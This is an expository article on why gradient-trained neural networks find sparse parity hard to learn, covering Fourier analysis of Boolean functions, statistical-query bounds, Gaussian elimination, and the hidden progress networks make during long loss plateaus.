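# Training small neural networks on parity problems: what it shows about how networks learn, and what it misses

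## The parity task and how a network is trained on it

A parity problem is a classification task on strings of bits. The correct answer depends on whether an odd or an even number of certain bits are on, and a learner must work out from labelled examples which bits those are. Theoretical computer scientists and cryptographers have studied the problem for decades. Since about 2020 researchers have also used it as a test case for neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers (the weights) that a training procedure tunes on examples. A small network trained on parity typically shows no visible improvement for a long time, then solves the task quite suddenly. Researchers have reported sudden gains in large language models too, and parity is simple enough to analyse with exact mathematics.

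### The light bulb and its switches

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, describe the task with a light bulb and a row of $n$ switches. Only $k$ of the switches control the bulb, and flipping any one of these toggles it, whatever the positions of the others. An observer who cannot touch the switches has to find those $k$ from a number of snapshots, each showing all $n$ switches in random positions and whether the bulb is lit. The difficulty comes from having to learn from random snapshots, since someone who could flip the switches one at a time would finish in $n$ flips.

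Writing the bits as +1 and −1 turns the rule into a product. O'Donnell, in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, a textbook on functions of bits, translates 0 into +1 and 1 into −1, so that −1 stands for a switch that is on. If $S$ is the set of relevant positions, the parity of an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is

$$\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i .$$

Each relevant bit that is on contributes a factor of −1, so the product is −1 when an odd number of them are on and +1 when an even number are. In 0/1 notation the same function is the exclusive or (XOR) of the relevant bits. The $(n,k)$ sparse parity problem is to find $S$ from labelled examples, where $S$ contains $k$ of the $n$ positions and every input string is equally likely.

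Take $n = 5$ and let bits 2 and 4 be the relevant ones. Here are four of the 32 possible inputs with their labels:

| Bits that are on (−1) | Bits that are off (+1) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 1, 3 and 4 | −1 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 1 and 5 | +1 |
| 1, 4 and 5 | 2 and 3 | −1 |
| 1 and 3 | 2, 4 and 5 | +1 |

Suppose the learner already knows that bit 2 matters, and a new input arrives with bit 2 at +1. Of the 32 possible inputs, 16 have bit 2 at +1. Bit 4 is +1 in eight of these, which gives the label +1, and −1 in the other eight, which gives the label −1. Both labels are therefore still equally likely. Knowing only bit 4 is no more helpful, but the two bits together determine the label. For larger $k$ too, knowing $k-1$ of the relevant bits leaves both labels equally likely. Edelman and colleagues therefore compare the examples to random noise for any learner that has not yet found all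 the relevant bits.

With so few bits, a person can solve the puzzle by elimination: checking all ten possible pairs against the table leaves only bits 2 and 4. But with 50 bits, of which 3 are relevant, there are 19,600 candidate triples, and in general the number of candidates grows roughly as $n^k$. Gradient-based training mostly cannot avoid this growth in work, a limit that can be stated fairly precisely.

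### A two-layer network

The usual small network in this literature has two layers of weights. For an input $x$ it computes

$$\hat{y}(x) = v^\top \sigma(Wx + b) + \beta .$$

$W$ is a table of numbers with $n$ columns and $r$ rows, one row for each hidden neuron. The number of hidden neurons, $r$, is the width of the network. Each neuron multiplies every input bit by the matching weight in its row, adds the results and a constant from $b$, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to the sum. A common choice for $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output layer multiplies each neuron's value by its weight in $v$, then adds the results and a constant $\beta$. The sign of the total is the predicted label.

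Two ReLU neurons are enough to classify all 32 inputs correctly in the five-bit example. One neuron computes the ReLU of $x_2 + x_4$, the other computes the ReLU of $-x_2 - x_4$, and the network's output is the sum of the two values minus 1. If the two bits agree, their sum is 2 or −2, so one neuron gives 2, the other gives 0, and the output is +1. If they differ, their sum is 0, so both neurons give 0 and the output is −1.

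So a small network can represent a sparse parity. This solution sets the weights on bits 1, 3 and 5 to zero, but training has to find something like it from random starting weights, with no indication of which columns of $W$ matter.

### Loss, gradient and SGD

Training requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network currently is. One common version is the squared loss, $\frac{1}{2}(y - \hat{y})^2$, where $y$ is the true label and $\hat{y}$ is the network's output. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the slopes and repeats this many times.

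Ideally each step would use the population gradient, the average over all $2^n$ possible inputs. For 50 bits that is about a million billion strings, so in practice the training program averages over a small random batch and accepts some noise in the estimate. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, the paper that did most to set up the modern version of the task, use the following update:

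$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \lambda_t \theta_t - \eta_t g_t .$$

Here $\theta_t$ is all the weights at step $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the average loss on that step's batch. The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the step size. The weight decay $\lambda_t$ shrinks every weight a little at each step, unless it is zero.

This rule is not specific to parity, and with refinements it trains networks far larger than those in the parity experiments. In their main grid of experiments, Barak and colleagues used strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which 2, 3 or 4 were relevant, and batches of between 1 and 1,024 examples. They counted a run as a success if the network labelled 8,192 test strings without error.

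### Fresh examples or a fixed dataset

In the online setting, every training step draws a new batch of random strings. The network's accuracy on the next batch is therefore a fair measure of its general accuracy, because training has not yet tuned the weights on those draws. Training longer also uses more data, since the total number of examples is the number of steps times the batch size. Barak and colleagues obtained their main results in this setting.

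In the offline setting, the experimenter draws $m$ examples once and the training program reuses them for the whole run. The error rate on these examples can differ from the error rate on new strings, so both need to be tracked. A network may fit every training example through some accident of the sample and still do no better than chance on new strings. In the four-row table above, for example, bit 5 happens to equal the label in every row. The rule "copy bit 5" therefore fits all four examples, but it is right on exactly half of the 32 possible inputs. One more example, with bit 5 at −1 and all the other bits at +1, would show that the rule is wrong.

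Edelman and colleagues worked in this offline setting to find out how far a wider network can make up for a smaller dataset, a question that does not arise in the same form when fresh data is unlimited. In the online setting, the number of steps a network takes to learn parity is also a measure of how much data it needed, but offline, 10,000 steps may mean thousands of passes over the same few hundred strings.

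### Every function of bits is a sum of parities

Parities have a second role, which explains why so much mathematics is available for them. Any function of $n$ bits, with any real numbers as its values, is a weighted sum of parities:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat{f}(S)\, \chi_S(x).$$

The sum runs over all subsets $S$ of the $n$ positions, and the parity of the empty set counts as the constant 1. Exactly one choice of weights works for each function. Mathematicians call this sum the Fourier expansion, by analogy with splitting a sound wave into pure tones, and the weight $\hat{f}(S)$ is the Fourier coefficient of $f$ on $S$.

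O'Donnell gives the majority vote of three bits as an example:

$$\mathrm{Maj}(x_1,x_2,x_3) = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_3 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2x_3 .$$

The coefficient on a parity is the average, over all inputs, of the function multiplied by that parity. Majority agrees with $x_1$ on six of the eight inputs and disagrees on two, so the coefficient on $x_1$ is $(6-2)/8 = \frac{1}{2}$. It agrees with the product $x_1x_2x_3$ only on the two inputs where all three bits are equal, so that coefficient is $(2-6)/8 = -\frac{1}{2}$. A Fourier coefficient therefore measures the correlation between the function and a parity. When the function's values are +1 and −1, the coefficient ranges from 1 for perfect agreement to −1 for perfect disagreement, and the squares of all the coefficients add up to 1. Majority has four nonzero coefficients, and the square of each is $\frac{1}{4}$.

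The method works because different parities are uncorrelated. Multiplying two parities cancels any bit that appears in both, since $x_i^2 = 1$, and leaves the parity of the bits that appear in only one. If the two sets of bits differ, at least one bit remains, and the product averages to zero because each bit is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability.

Parity is hard to learn because the target $\chi_S$ has a coefficient of 1 on $S$ and 0 on every other set, however close to $S$. In the five-bit example, someone who guesses bits 2 and 5 has one of the two right, but the parity of those bits matches the label on exactly half of all inputs, the same as if both were wrong. Barak and colleagues make the general point that a learner can't use correlation with the label to tell which indices in a guess are correct unless all of them are.

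The expansion applies to the network as well as to the target. A hidden neuron is a function of the input bits, so it has its own Fourier coefficients, and small differences among them drive the hidden progress that happens while the loss is flat. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) uses the same expansion beyond two-layer networks, to study transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

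### Tasks that share the name

Researchers use the word "parity" for at least three learning problems, and results about one do not automatically hold for the others.

In sparse parity, only a few of the input bits are relevant, and the learner has to find them. The rule is trivial once it has, so nearly all the difficulty is in the search.

Full parity is the parity of all $n$ input bits. Only one subset has size $n$, so there is no subset to search for. The function itself is demanding because flipping any single input bit must flip the output, so a network that ignores even one bit can do no better than chance.

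A test of length generalisation uses strings longer than any in the training data. The two-layer network above cannot accept such strings, because it has one column of weights for each input bit and none for extra bits. The test needs an architecture that reads sequences of varying length, and Barak and colleagues mention that researchers use parity as a benchmark for length generalisation in transformers. A transformer that handles strings of 40 bits but fails at 100 has found the relevant bits but failed to extend its procedure beyond the lengths that training required.

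### From XOR to sparse parity

XOR, the parity of two bits, entered the field through *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. They studied an early kind of network in which learning adjusted only the final layer. The simplest case is a single unit that adds up its weighted inputs and switches on when the sum exceeds a threshold $t$. To compute XOR in 0/1 notation, the unit must stay off for (0,0), so $t$ cannot be negative. It must switch on for (1,0) and (0,1), so each of the two weights must exceed $t$. It must stay off for (1,1), so the sum of the weights must not exceed $t$. No pair of weights meets all these conditions, because two weights that each exceed a non-negative $t$ also add up to more than $t$.

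Minsky and Papert also proved, more generally, that the machine can compute the parity of its whole input only if at least one intermediate unit connects to every input bit.

*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) explains that networks without hidden units fail on XOR because they tend to map similar inputs to similar outputs. In XOR, the inputs that overlap least, (0,0) and (1,1), need the same output. A single hidden unit solves the problem by switching on only when both inputs are on and then sending a strong negative signal that keeps the output off.

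Minsky and Papert knew that hidden units remove the limitation, as Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledge, but there was no dependable way to train them. In a network with linear outputs and no hidden units, the squared error forms a bowl with one lowest point, and gradient descent is sure to reach it. With hidden units, that guarantee no longer holds. The 1985 report gave an efficient way to compute the gradient for hidden weights, by passing error signals backwards from the output. XOR and parity were the first two problems in its simulations.

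In a popular version of this history, repeated in Goel's (2024) lecture slides *Understanding Training Dynamics in Deep Learning Using Simplified Models*, the XOR problem persuaded everyone to abandon deep learning. According to Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, readers took *Perceptrons* as proof that the neural-net approach was dead, when it had shown something much narrower about one-layer perceptrons.

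Some researchers kept working on parity afterwards. In the early 2000s, for example, work on "neural cryptography" used networks known as parity machines, which output the sign of a product of several weighted sums. Goel dates the recent revival to 2020, with experiments by Daniely and Malach and theory by Ben Arous and coauthors. Daniely and Malach made the problem tractable by choosing input distributions that contain hints about the relevant bits. In 2022, Barak and colleagues used uniformly random strings, which lack those hints, because there was already a lot of theory about how hard that case must be.

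In 1969 the question was whether a certain kind of network could represent parity at all. By 2022 it was how SGD finds a solution known to exist. Goel's practical motive is that large models are too big and have too many interacting parts to analyse theoretically, so it makes sense to build small, controllable tasks that reproduce the behaviour of interest. Sparse parity suits this well because the experimenter chooses $S$ and can check at any point in training whether the weights on those positions are growing. Raising $n$ or $k$ also makes the task harder by a calculable amount.

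Parity also attracted researchers because of its learning curves. Barak and colleagues open their paper with reports of language models that could do certain tasks only above a critical size, and with grokking, in which a network fits its training set early and generalises to new examples much later. Their parity networks improved abruptly too, with error staying near chance for most of the run and then falling rapidly. The comparison with language models is loose, because the parity networks improved suddenly as training time increased, while the language-model reports described jumps between models of different sizes.

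## Why gradient descent finds parity hard

A network of modest size can represent any parity, and a few dozen examples are usually enough to identify the right one. The hard part is finding it by gradient descent, which can take an astronomical number of steps.

### Few neurons and few examples are enough

Shoshani and Shamir (2025) prove in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that $k+1$ ReLU neurons can compute any parity of $k$ input bits exactly. The parity depends only on how many of those bits are on, and that count takes $k+1$ values, from 0 to $k$. A neuron with equal weights on those bits and zero on the rest computes a function of the count that bends at one point. A weighted sum of $k+1$ such neurons, with bends in different places, can form a zigzag that alternates between +1 and −1 as the count increases.

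Identifying the relevant bits also takes few examples. With 50 bits, 3 of them relevant, there are 19,600 candidate sets. A wrong set matches the label on half of all inputs, so each new random example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets. Fourteen labels can form only 16,384 patterns, too few to distinguish 19,600 sets, so the minimum is 15 examples. After 15 random examples, an average of 0.6 wrong sets remain, and after 21, the chance that any remain is below 1%.

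With 25 relevant bits out of 50, there are about $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ candidate sets, but the minimum number of examples rises only to 47, and with 54 the chance that a wrong set still fits them all is below 1%. At a million sets per second, a computer could check all 19,600 triples one by one in a fraction of a second, but the larger search would take four years. Barak and colleagues call sparse parity "statistically easy but computationally hard" for this reason.

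### A nearly correct guess earns nothing

Search is easier when a partly correct guess scores better than a completely wrong one. This doesn't happen with parity, because different parities are uncorrelated (orthogonal). Of the $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ candidates, one scores 100% and all the others score 50%, including those with 24 of the 25 relevant bits right.

Majority vote is very different: each single bit is correlated with the outcome, so a learner can find the voters one at a time.

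Gradient descent works by small improvements, which makes parity hard to learn because a guess with only some of the right bits predicts no better than chance. But training doesn't have to test parities one at a time, since a single neuron can correlate slightly with a great many of them at once. We can calculate how much this helps.

### How little the gradient depends on the target

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, bounded how much the population gradient can reveal about the target. With the squared loss, the slope for a single weight $w$ is

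$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{y}\,\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial w}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[y\,\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial w}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all inputs. The label $y$ does not appear in the first term, so that term is the same for every target. The second term is the average product of the target parity and the function $g = \partial \hat{y}/\partial w$. In other words, it is the Fourier coefficient of $g$ on the relevant set $S$.

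The squares of all the Fourier coefficients of $g$ add up to the average of $g^2$. That is a fixed budget, and the candidate parities have to share it. With $N$ candidates, the average squared coefficient is at most the average of $g^2$ divided by $N$. Adding this up over all the weights gives the theorem:

$$\mathrm{Var} \le \frac{G^2}{N}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}$ is the average squared amount by which the gradient differs from one target to another, and $G^2$ is a bound on the average squared size of the network's slopes $\partial \hat{y}/\partial w$. The argument doesn't depend on the form of the network, so it also applies to deeper or wider ones.

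The part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically no larger than $G/\sqrt{N}$. With 50 input bits, this bound is $G/140$ when 3 bits are relevant and about $G/(11\text{ million})$ when 25 are.

If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, it takes roughly ten thousand tosses to notice, because the random error in the fraction of heads shrinks only with the square root of the number of tosses. A bias a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many tosses. Training on the 25-bit parity is like tossing a coin with a bias of about one part in 11 million. Sampling noise hides the bias until the learner has averaged over roughly $10^{14}$ examples, which is again the number of candidate sets. Changing the architecture changes the bias, but for nearly all targets it is just as hard to detect.

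Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained a network with one hidden layer of $10n$ ReLU neurons on randomly chosen parities, including each bit in the relevant set with probability 1/2. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as $n$ grew. At around 30 bits, where there are about a billion possible sets, the network did no better than chance in any reasonable time.

### The statistical query bound

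Learning theorists had known of the same obstacle since Michael Kearns's 1998 paper on statistical queries. A statistical query (SQ) algorithm submits a function $\varphi(x,y)$ with values between −1 and 1 and receives its average over the data, correct to within some tolerance $\tau$. It has no access to individual examples. Gradient descent roughly fits this description, since each slope is the average of a function of the input and label. Kearns proved that any SQ algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn some parity on $n$ bits.

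A counting argument shows why the learner needs many queries. Every reply could be the value the learner would get if the labels were coin flips. Such a reply is within tolerance for any target whose correlation with the query is at most $\tau$. A query's squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so each reply rules out at most $1/\tau^2$ parities. With $N$ candidates, the learner needs about $N\tau^2$ queries to narrow them down.

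For 25 relevant bits out of 50 and a tolerance of 0.001, each query eliminates at most a million candidates, and the learner needs more than 100 million queries. For 3 relevant bits, the same tolerance is no obstacle because there are only 19,600 candidates. More precise averages would lower the number of queries required.

Gradient training can therefore learn parities with small $k$, but the training required grows steeply with $k$. In Barak and colleagues' experiments, networks learned small instances after roughly $n^{O(k)}$ steps, meaning $n$ to a power proportional to $k$, which is close to the SQ bound. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) cites a later proof that a two-layer network can learn a $k$-bit parity from about $n^{k-1}$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the SQ bound.

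### Gaussian elimination and the effect of noise

An algorithm that handles examples individually has a much easier time. In 0/1 notation the label is the sum of the relevant bits, with only its oddness or evenness kept. Let $s_i$ be 1 if bit $i$ is relevant and 0 if not. Each example then gives a linear equation in the unknowns $s_1, \dots, s_n$, under arithmetic in which $1 + 1 = 0$. The four examples in the five-bit table of the previous section become

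$$\begin{aligned} s_2 + s_5 &= 1, & s_2 + s_3 + s_4 &= 0,\\ s_1 + s_4 + s_5 &= 1, & s_1 + s_3 &= 0. \end{aligned}$$

Four sets satisfy all of these: {2,4}, {5}, {1,2,3} and {1,3,4,5}. The set {5} is the misleading rule "copy bit 5". An example with only bit 5 on has label 0, so $s_5 = 0$, which leaves {2,4} and {1,2,3}. A second example, with only bit 1 on, also has label 0, so $s_1 = 0$ and only {2,4} remains.

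Gaussian elimination does this systematically by adding equations together to remove unknowns. With 50 bits, it takes on the order of $50^3 = 125{,}000$ elementary operations. Sixty random examples determine the answer with a probability above 99.9%, whether 3 bits are relevant or 25. The method falls outside the SQ model because it adds together exact individual examples, which an SQ algorithm cannot access.

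Noise in the labels removes most of this advantage. If each label is wrong with probability 10%, the sum of two equations is wrong 18% of the time, and the sum of 25 is wrong 49.8% of the time, almost as often as a random guess. With 50 bits, a solver can still succeed by drawing batches of 50 examples and testing each answer on fresh data, because about one batch in 200 has no wrong labels. With 500 bits, the chance that a batch of 500 has no wrong labels is about $10^{-23}$. No known algorithm solves the noisy problem in polynomial time in general, and cryptographers have built schemes on the assumption that none exists.

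Noise affects averages far less. Flipping 10% of the labels at random shrinks every correlation with the label to 80% of its former size and does no other harm. An SQ algorithm therefore loses little to noise, but it cannot exploit the fact that every label in clean data is correct.

### SGD is not always an SQ algorithm

SGD computes gradients from batches of examples, so the SQ bound does not automatically apply to it. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) point out that a nearly constant gradient gives a strong intuition for why parity is hard, but that turning this intuition into a proof is far from trivial. They show that SGD with small enough batches can learn parities in polynomial time, given carefully designed starting weights that contain no information about the target.

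*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows when this escape is possible. It depends on the batch size $b$ relative to the precision $\rho$, the step to which the computer rounds each gradient value. If $b$ is below $1/(8\rho)$, SGD on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from individual samples, including Gaussian elimination. If $b$ is well above $\log(n)/\rho^2$, SGD can do no more than an SQ algorithm. With $\rho = 2^{-10}$, or about 0.001, the escape is possible for batches of fewer than 128 examples and impossible for batches well above a million times $\log(n)$.

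Parity shows why precision matters. The average of a bit over a batch of $b$ examples is the number of ones divided by $b$, so a precise enough average reveals whether that number is odd or even. Finding this for every bit and for the labels amounts to adding all the equations in the batch modulo 2, which gives a valid equation for Gaussian elimination. Rounding the averages more coarsely than $1/b$ destroys this information.

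Some networks trained by SGD can therefore learn parity in polynomial time, although popular accounts sometimes claim that none can. But the 2021 construction has little bearing on ordinary training, because it in effect builds the solution method into the network beforehand. The network's gradients deliver the data in a usable form, and its other parts carry out the chosen algorithm. Nobody has shown that anything similar arises in standard architectures with standard random weights.

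### Full parity and the choice of starting weights

The bounds so far apply to a target drawn at random or to the worst target for a given algorithm. They don't apply to a single target known in advance, because an algorithm could just output it. Full parity is such a target. It has only one candidate set, so an SQ algorithm needs no queries, but standard networks still fail to learn it once $n$ is moderately large.

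Shoshani and Shamir explain this failure for a two-layer ReLU network whose starting weights are drawn from a Gaussian centered on zero. They assume that training follows the population gradient, with a little Gaussian noise added at each step, and uses the correlation loss $-y\hat{y}$, which is lower when the output $\hat{y}$ agrees with the label $y$. For any fixed parity of $k$ bits, the average of $y\hat{y}$ almost certainly stays below $e^{-k/18}$ in absolute value, unless the number of steps or some other quantity, such as the width, is exponentially large in $k$.

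The gradient for a hidden neuron's weights depends on a Fourier coefficient of a step function, which is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. If all the neuron's weights are equal, this function is a majority vote, and its coefficient on the full parity is fairly large, about 0.056 in absolute value for 51 bits. With Gaussian weights, the typical coefficient for 51 bits is below 0.0042 by Shoshani and Shamir's bound, which shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. The added noise then overwhelms the gradient, and the weights drift almost at random.

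The constants in this theorem are loose. For a network with 1,000 hidden neurons, starting weights of variance $1/n$ and 10,000 steps, its conditions hold only for parities of roughly 1,300 bits or more, whereas training in the 2017 experiments had stalled at around 30 bits. The theorem also does not cover ordinary SGD, and it covers the squared loss only for a single neuron. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that the difficulty extends to a very broad class of architectures, but that remains unproven.

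Changing the starting weights can reverse the result. In their 2024 paper, Abbe and colleagues set each hidden weight to +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip. A neuron's weighted sum is then $n - 2D$, where $D$ is the number of positions in which the input and the weights differ. $D$ is even exactly when the full parity of the input matches the full parity of the weights. Each hidden neuron's sum therefore determines the input's parity before training starts, and the output layer only has to learn to compute the parity from these sums.

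With the correlation loss, one step of full gradient descent on the output weights is enough to learn parity, given on the order of $n^4$ ReLU neurons. If the neurons' values are capped at 5, on the order of $n^2$ neurons are enough. The hinge loss, which penalises answers that are wrong or too close to zero, also works for full parity, even with Gaussian noise added to each starting weight, as long as the noise's standard deviation is at most a constant divided by $n$. But noise with a large enough constant standard deviation prevents learning, as do fully Gaussian starting weights.

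This trick helps only when nearly all the bits are relevant. If the numbers of relevant and irrelevant bits both grow with $n$, large-batch SGD with limited precision fails for any starting distribution that treats the input positions alike. With 25 relevant bits out of 50, there are still $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ possible sets to search.

### What a trained language model can still work out

All these limits apply to finding $S$ by adjusting a network's weights in response to labelled examples of the parity. They don't limit what an already trained model can do with the same examples in its prompt. A language model trained on text that describes linear algebra may recognise the examples as a system of equations and solve it by elimination, in writing or by running code. It learned to do this from a much richer training signal than the labels of a hidden parity. Training on written-out intermediate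 steps also changes how hard parity is to learn. Language model training may itself contain parity-like obstacles, but that is a separate conjecture.

Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of route in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, means choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on a sample. Their method, LLM-PV (called LLM-ERM in an earlier version of the paper), splits 200 labelled examples in half. A language model receives one half and proposes up to five Python programs that might have produced the labels. A separate procedure runs the programs on the other half and keeps the one with the fewest errors. The language model receives no feedback from those errors, and its weights do not change.

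The test strings had 100 bits. The parity tasks covered all the bits, the first half, a random 3 and a random 10. For the last of these there are about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ candidate sets. Accuracy on 10,000 new strings for LLM-PV and the trained networks, and on test strings for direct answering, was as follows, in percent:

| Method | All 100 bits | First 50 bits | Random 3 bits | Random 10 bits |
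|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models of 1–2 billion weights, trained from scratch or fine-tuned | 49.3–52.2 | 48.6–51.3 | 49.7–54.3 | 50.3–51.3 |
| GPT-5-Thinking giving labels directly, with tools | 99.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| LLM-PV with GPT-5-Thinking, no tools | 100 | 51.1 | 50.1 | 50.4 |
| LLM-PV with GPT-5-Thinking, with tools | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Two hundred examples is very few for training a network, but gradient descent also failed here with far more. A 75-million-weight model trained on 100,000 examples of the random 10-bit task fitted all of them but scored 50.7% on new strings.

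LLM-PV's results depended on tools. Without them, GPT-5-Thinking found only the full parity, which a model can guess without any search. With tools, it could write and run code while looking for a rule, and Gaussian elimination is an obvious candidate for that code. A hundred equations in 100 unknowns leave about one wrong set on average, and the other 100 examples would almost certainly rule it out. The results are therefore good evidence that a language model with tools can recover a hidden parity that gradient training on the same labels fails to find, but much weaker evidence about reasoning without tools.

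The method also depends on the language model proposing the right program reasonably often. If half of its proposals are correct, all five will be wrong in only one run out of 32. If only one in a million is correct, checking the programs on held-out data will not help. On a task whose labels came from SHA-256, a cryptographic function designed to have no exploitable pattern, LLM-PV with GPT-5-Thinking and tools scored 50.1%.

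## Hidden progress during the plateau

Gradient training has no realistic chance of finding 25 relevant bits out of 50, but small networks do learn parities of two, three or four bits. For most of the run, their loss and accuracy barely change. Barak and colleagues asked whether SGD is changing the weights randomly during this plateau until it happens to find the relevant bits, or making steady progress that doesn't show up in the loss or accuracy.

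### Fifteen configurations

The main experiments covered 15 network configurations. Six were two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden neurons and either the ReLU or the power function $z^k$ as the nonlinearity. Eight were single neurons with a nonlinearity that goes up and down, such as a zigzag or a sine wave, so that one neuron can compute a parity. The last was a PolyNet, which multiplies $k$ weighted sums of the input bits together.

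Barak and colleagues trained each configuration on the tasks and batch sizes listed earlier, up to 4 relevant bits out of 30. They also varied the loss function and the distribution of the starting weights, and tried four learning rates. Every combination of settings met the success criterion, which required at least 5 of 25 runs to reach perfect test accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of the learning rates.

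This criterion is lenient, since a configuration can pass even if 20 of its 25 runs fail at the best learning rate. But failures were rare in all 15 configurations when the batches were large enough. A small transformer and two-layer networks with only $k$ hidden neurons were less reliable and passed only with batches of 16 or more. The transformer also needed Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

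The number of training steps needed to succeed grew roughly as $c \cdot n^{\alpha k}$, where $c$ and $\alpha$ are small constants that depend on the architecture. If $\alpha$ were 1, increasing $n$ from 10 bits to 30 would multiply the number of steps by 9 for $k=2$ and by 81 for $k=4$.

Almost all configurations showed the plateau. The exceptions were the two-layer networks with the $z^k$ nonlinearity and 100 or 1,000 neurons, whose error fell steadily from the start when the batches were large. Barak and colleagues left the reason open, but these exceptions show that a parity can be hard to learn without producing a plateau.

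### Evidence against random search

Barak and colleagues give four reasons to doubt that SGD searches at random until it finds the solution. The flat curves suggest this explanation, and the training times alone do not rule it out, because trying random sets of $k$ positions would also take about $n^k$ attempts.

Nothing in the networks favoured rules with few relevant bits, yet training time depended strongly on $k$, the number of relevant bits. The chance that random weights land close to a sparse solution shrinks exponentially with $n$, the number of input bits, so a random search through the weights should take on the order of $2^n$ steps regardless of $k$. For 30 bits that is about a billion steps, but the networks needed at most 100,000.

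A random search also sometimes succeeds early. If every guess has the same small chance of success, about 1% of runs finish within the first hundredth of the average time, or roughly 10,000 runs in a million. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and saw no successes near the start, though some runs took far longer than usual.

Runs that started from the same initial weights but trained on different random examples finished at similar times, while runs with different initial weights finished at very different times. A search driven by the randomness of the batches would show the opposite pattern.

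Finally, the power law broke down for longer strings. With a constant learning rate, the exponent of $n$ grew as $n$ increased, whereas the exponent for random search over sets would stay the same. This is evidence against guessing, but it also suggests that the $n^{\alpha k}$ rule may not hold for large instances.

Experiments with very wide networks also suggest that neurons don't find the answer by random guessing. If each neuron guessed independently, a thousand neurons would find the answer about a thousand times sooner than one. Barak and colleagues found no such speed-up when they varied the width from one neuron to 3 million, using parities of 3 bits out of 30, 40 and 50, with 1,000 runs per setting. Extra neurons mainly made very slow runs less common.

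Networks with 100 ReLU neurons still learned a 3-bit parity of 50 bits when 49% of the training labels were flipped, so SGD also can't be imitating Gaussian elimination, which needs clean labels. Noise at that level shrinks every correlation to 2% of its original size. A method based on averages still works under these conditions, but it needs about 2,500 times as many examples.

The network also does more than reweight the features it had at the start. Barak and colleagues prove that, for networks this small, no fixed set of features can fit every sparse parity. The single neurons with no trainable output layer are a simpler example. They have no features to reweight, so they can learn the parity only by changing their input weights.

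### One neuron and one gradient step

The slopes at the very start of training already contain enough information to find the relevant bits. The simplest case is a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1, with the correlation loss $-y\hat{y}$ and an odd number of bits $n$. The neuron is active when its input contains more +1s than −1s. Let $M(x)$ be 1 for those inputs and 0 for the rest. The population gradient for weight $w_i$ is then

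$$g_i = -\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\,x_i\,M(x)\right].$$

The label $y$ is the product of the $k$ relevant bits. If bit $i$ is relevant, multiplying by $x_i$ cancels it, since $x_i^2 = 1$, and leaves a product of $k-1$ bits. If bit $i$ is irrelevant, multiplying by $x_i$ adds it, which gives a product of $k+1$ bits. So

$$g_i = \begin{cases} -\hat{M}(S \setminus \{i\}) & \text{if } i \text{ is relevant,}\\ -\hat{M}(S \cup \{i\}) & \text{if } i \text{ is irrelevant,}\end{cases}$$

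where $\hat{M}$ is the Fourier coefficient of $M$ on the set in brackets. The two kinds of weight get different slopes whenever $M$ correlates differently with parities of $k-1$ and $k+1$ bits.

In the five-bit example, bits 2 and 4 are relevant, and the neuron is active on 16 of the 32 inputs. The slope for $w_2$ depends on $x_4$, which is +1 on 11 of these 16 inputs and −1 on the other 5. The average of $x_4 M(x)$ over all 32 inputs is $(11-5)/32 = 3/16$, so the slope is $-3/16$. The slope for $w_4$ is the same.

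The slope for $w_1$ depends on the product $x_1x_2x_4$, which is +1 on 7 of the active inputs and −1 on 9. The average is $(7-9)/32 = -1/16$, and the slope is $+1/16$. By symmetry, $w_3$ and $w_5$ have the same slope.

Gradient descent moves each weight against its slope. After one step with learning rate $\eta$, the two relevant weights are $1 + \frac{3}{16}\eta$ and the three irrelevant ones are $1 - \frac{1}{16}\eta$. This neuron can't compute the parity by itself, and its predictions are still no better than chance, but its weights show which bits matter.

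The function $M$ is half the majority vote plus a constant, and there are exact formulas for all the Fourier coefficients of majority. For even $k$, the slope on a relevant weight is $(n-k)/(k-1)$ times as large in absolute value as the slope on an irrelevant one. This ratio is 3 in the example. With 51 bits, it is 49 for $k=2$ and about 16 for $k=4$.

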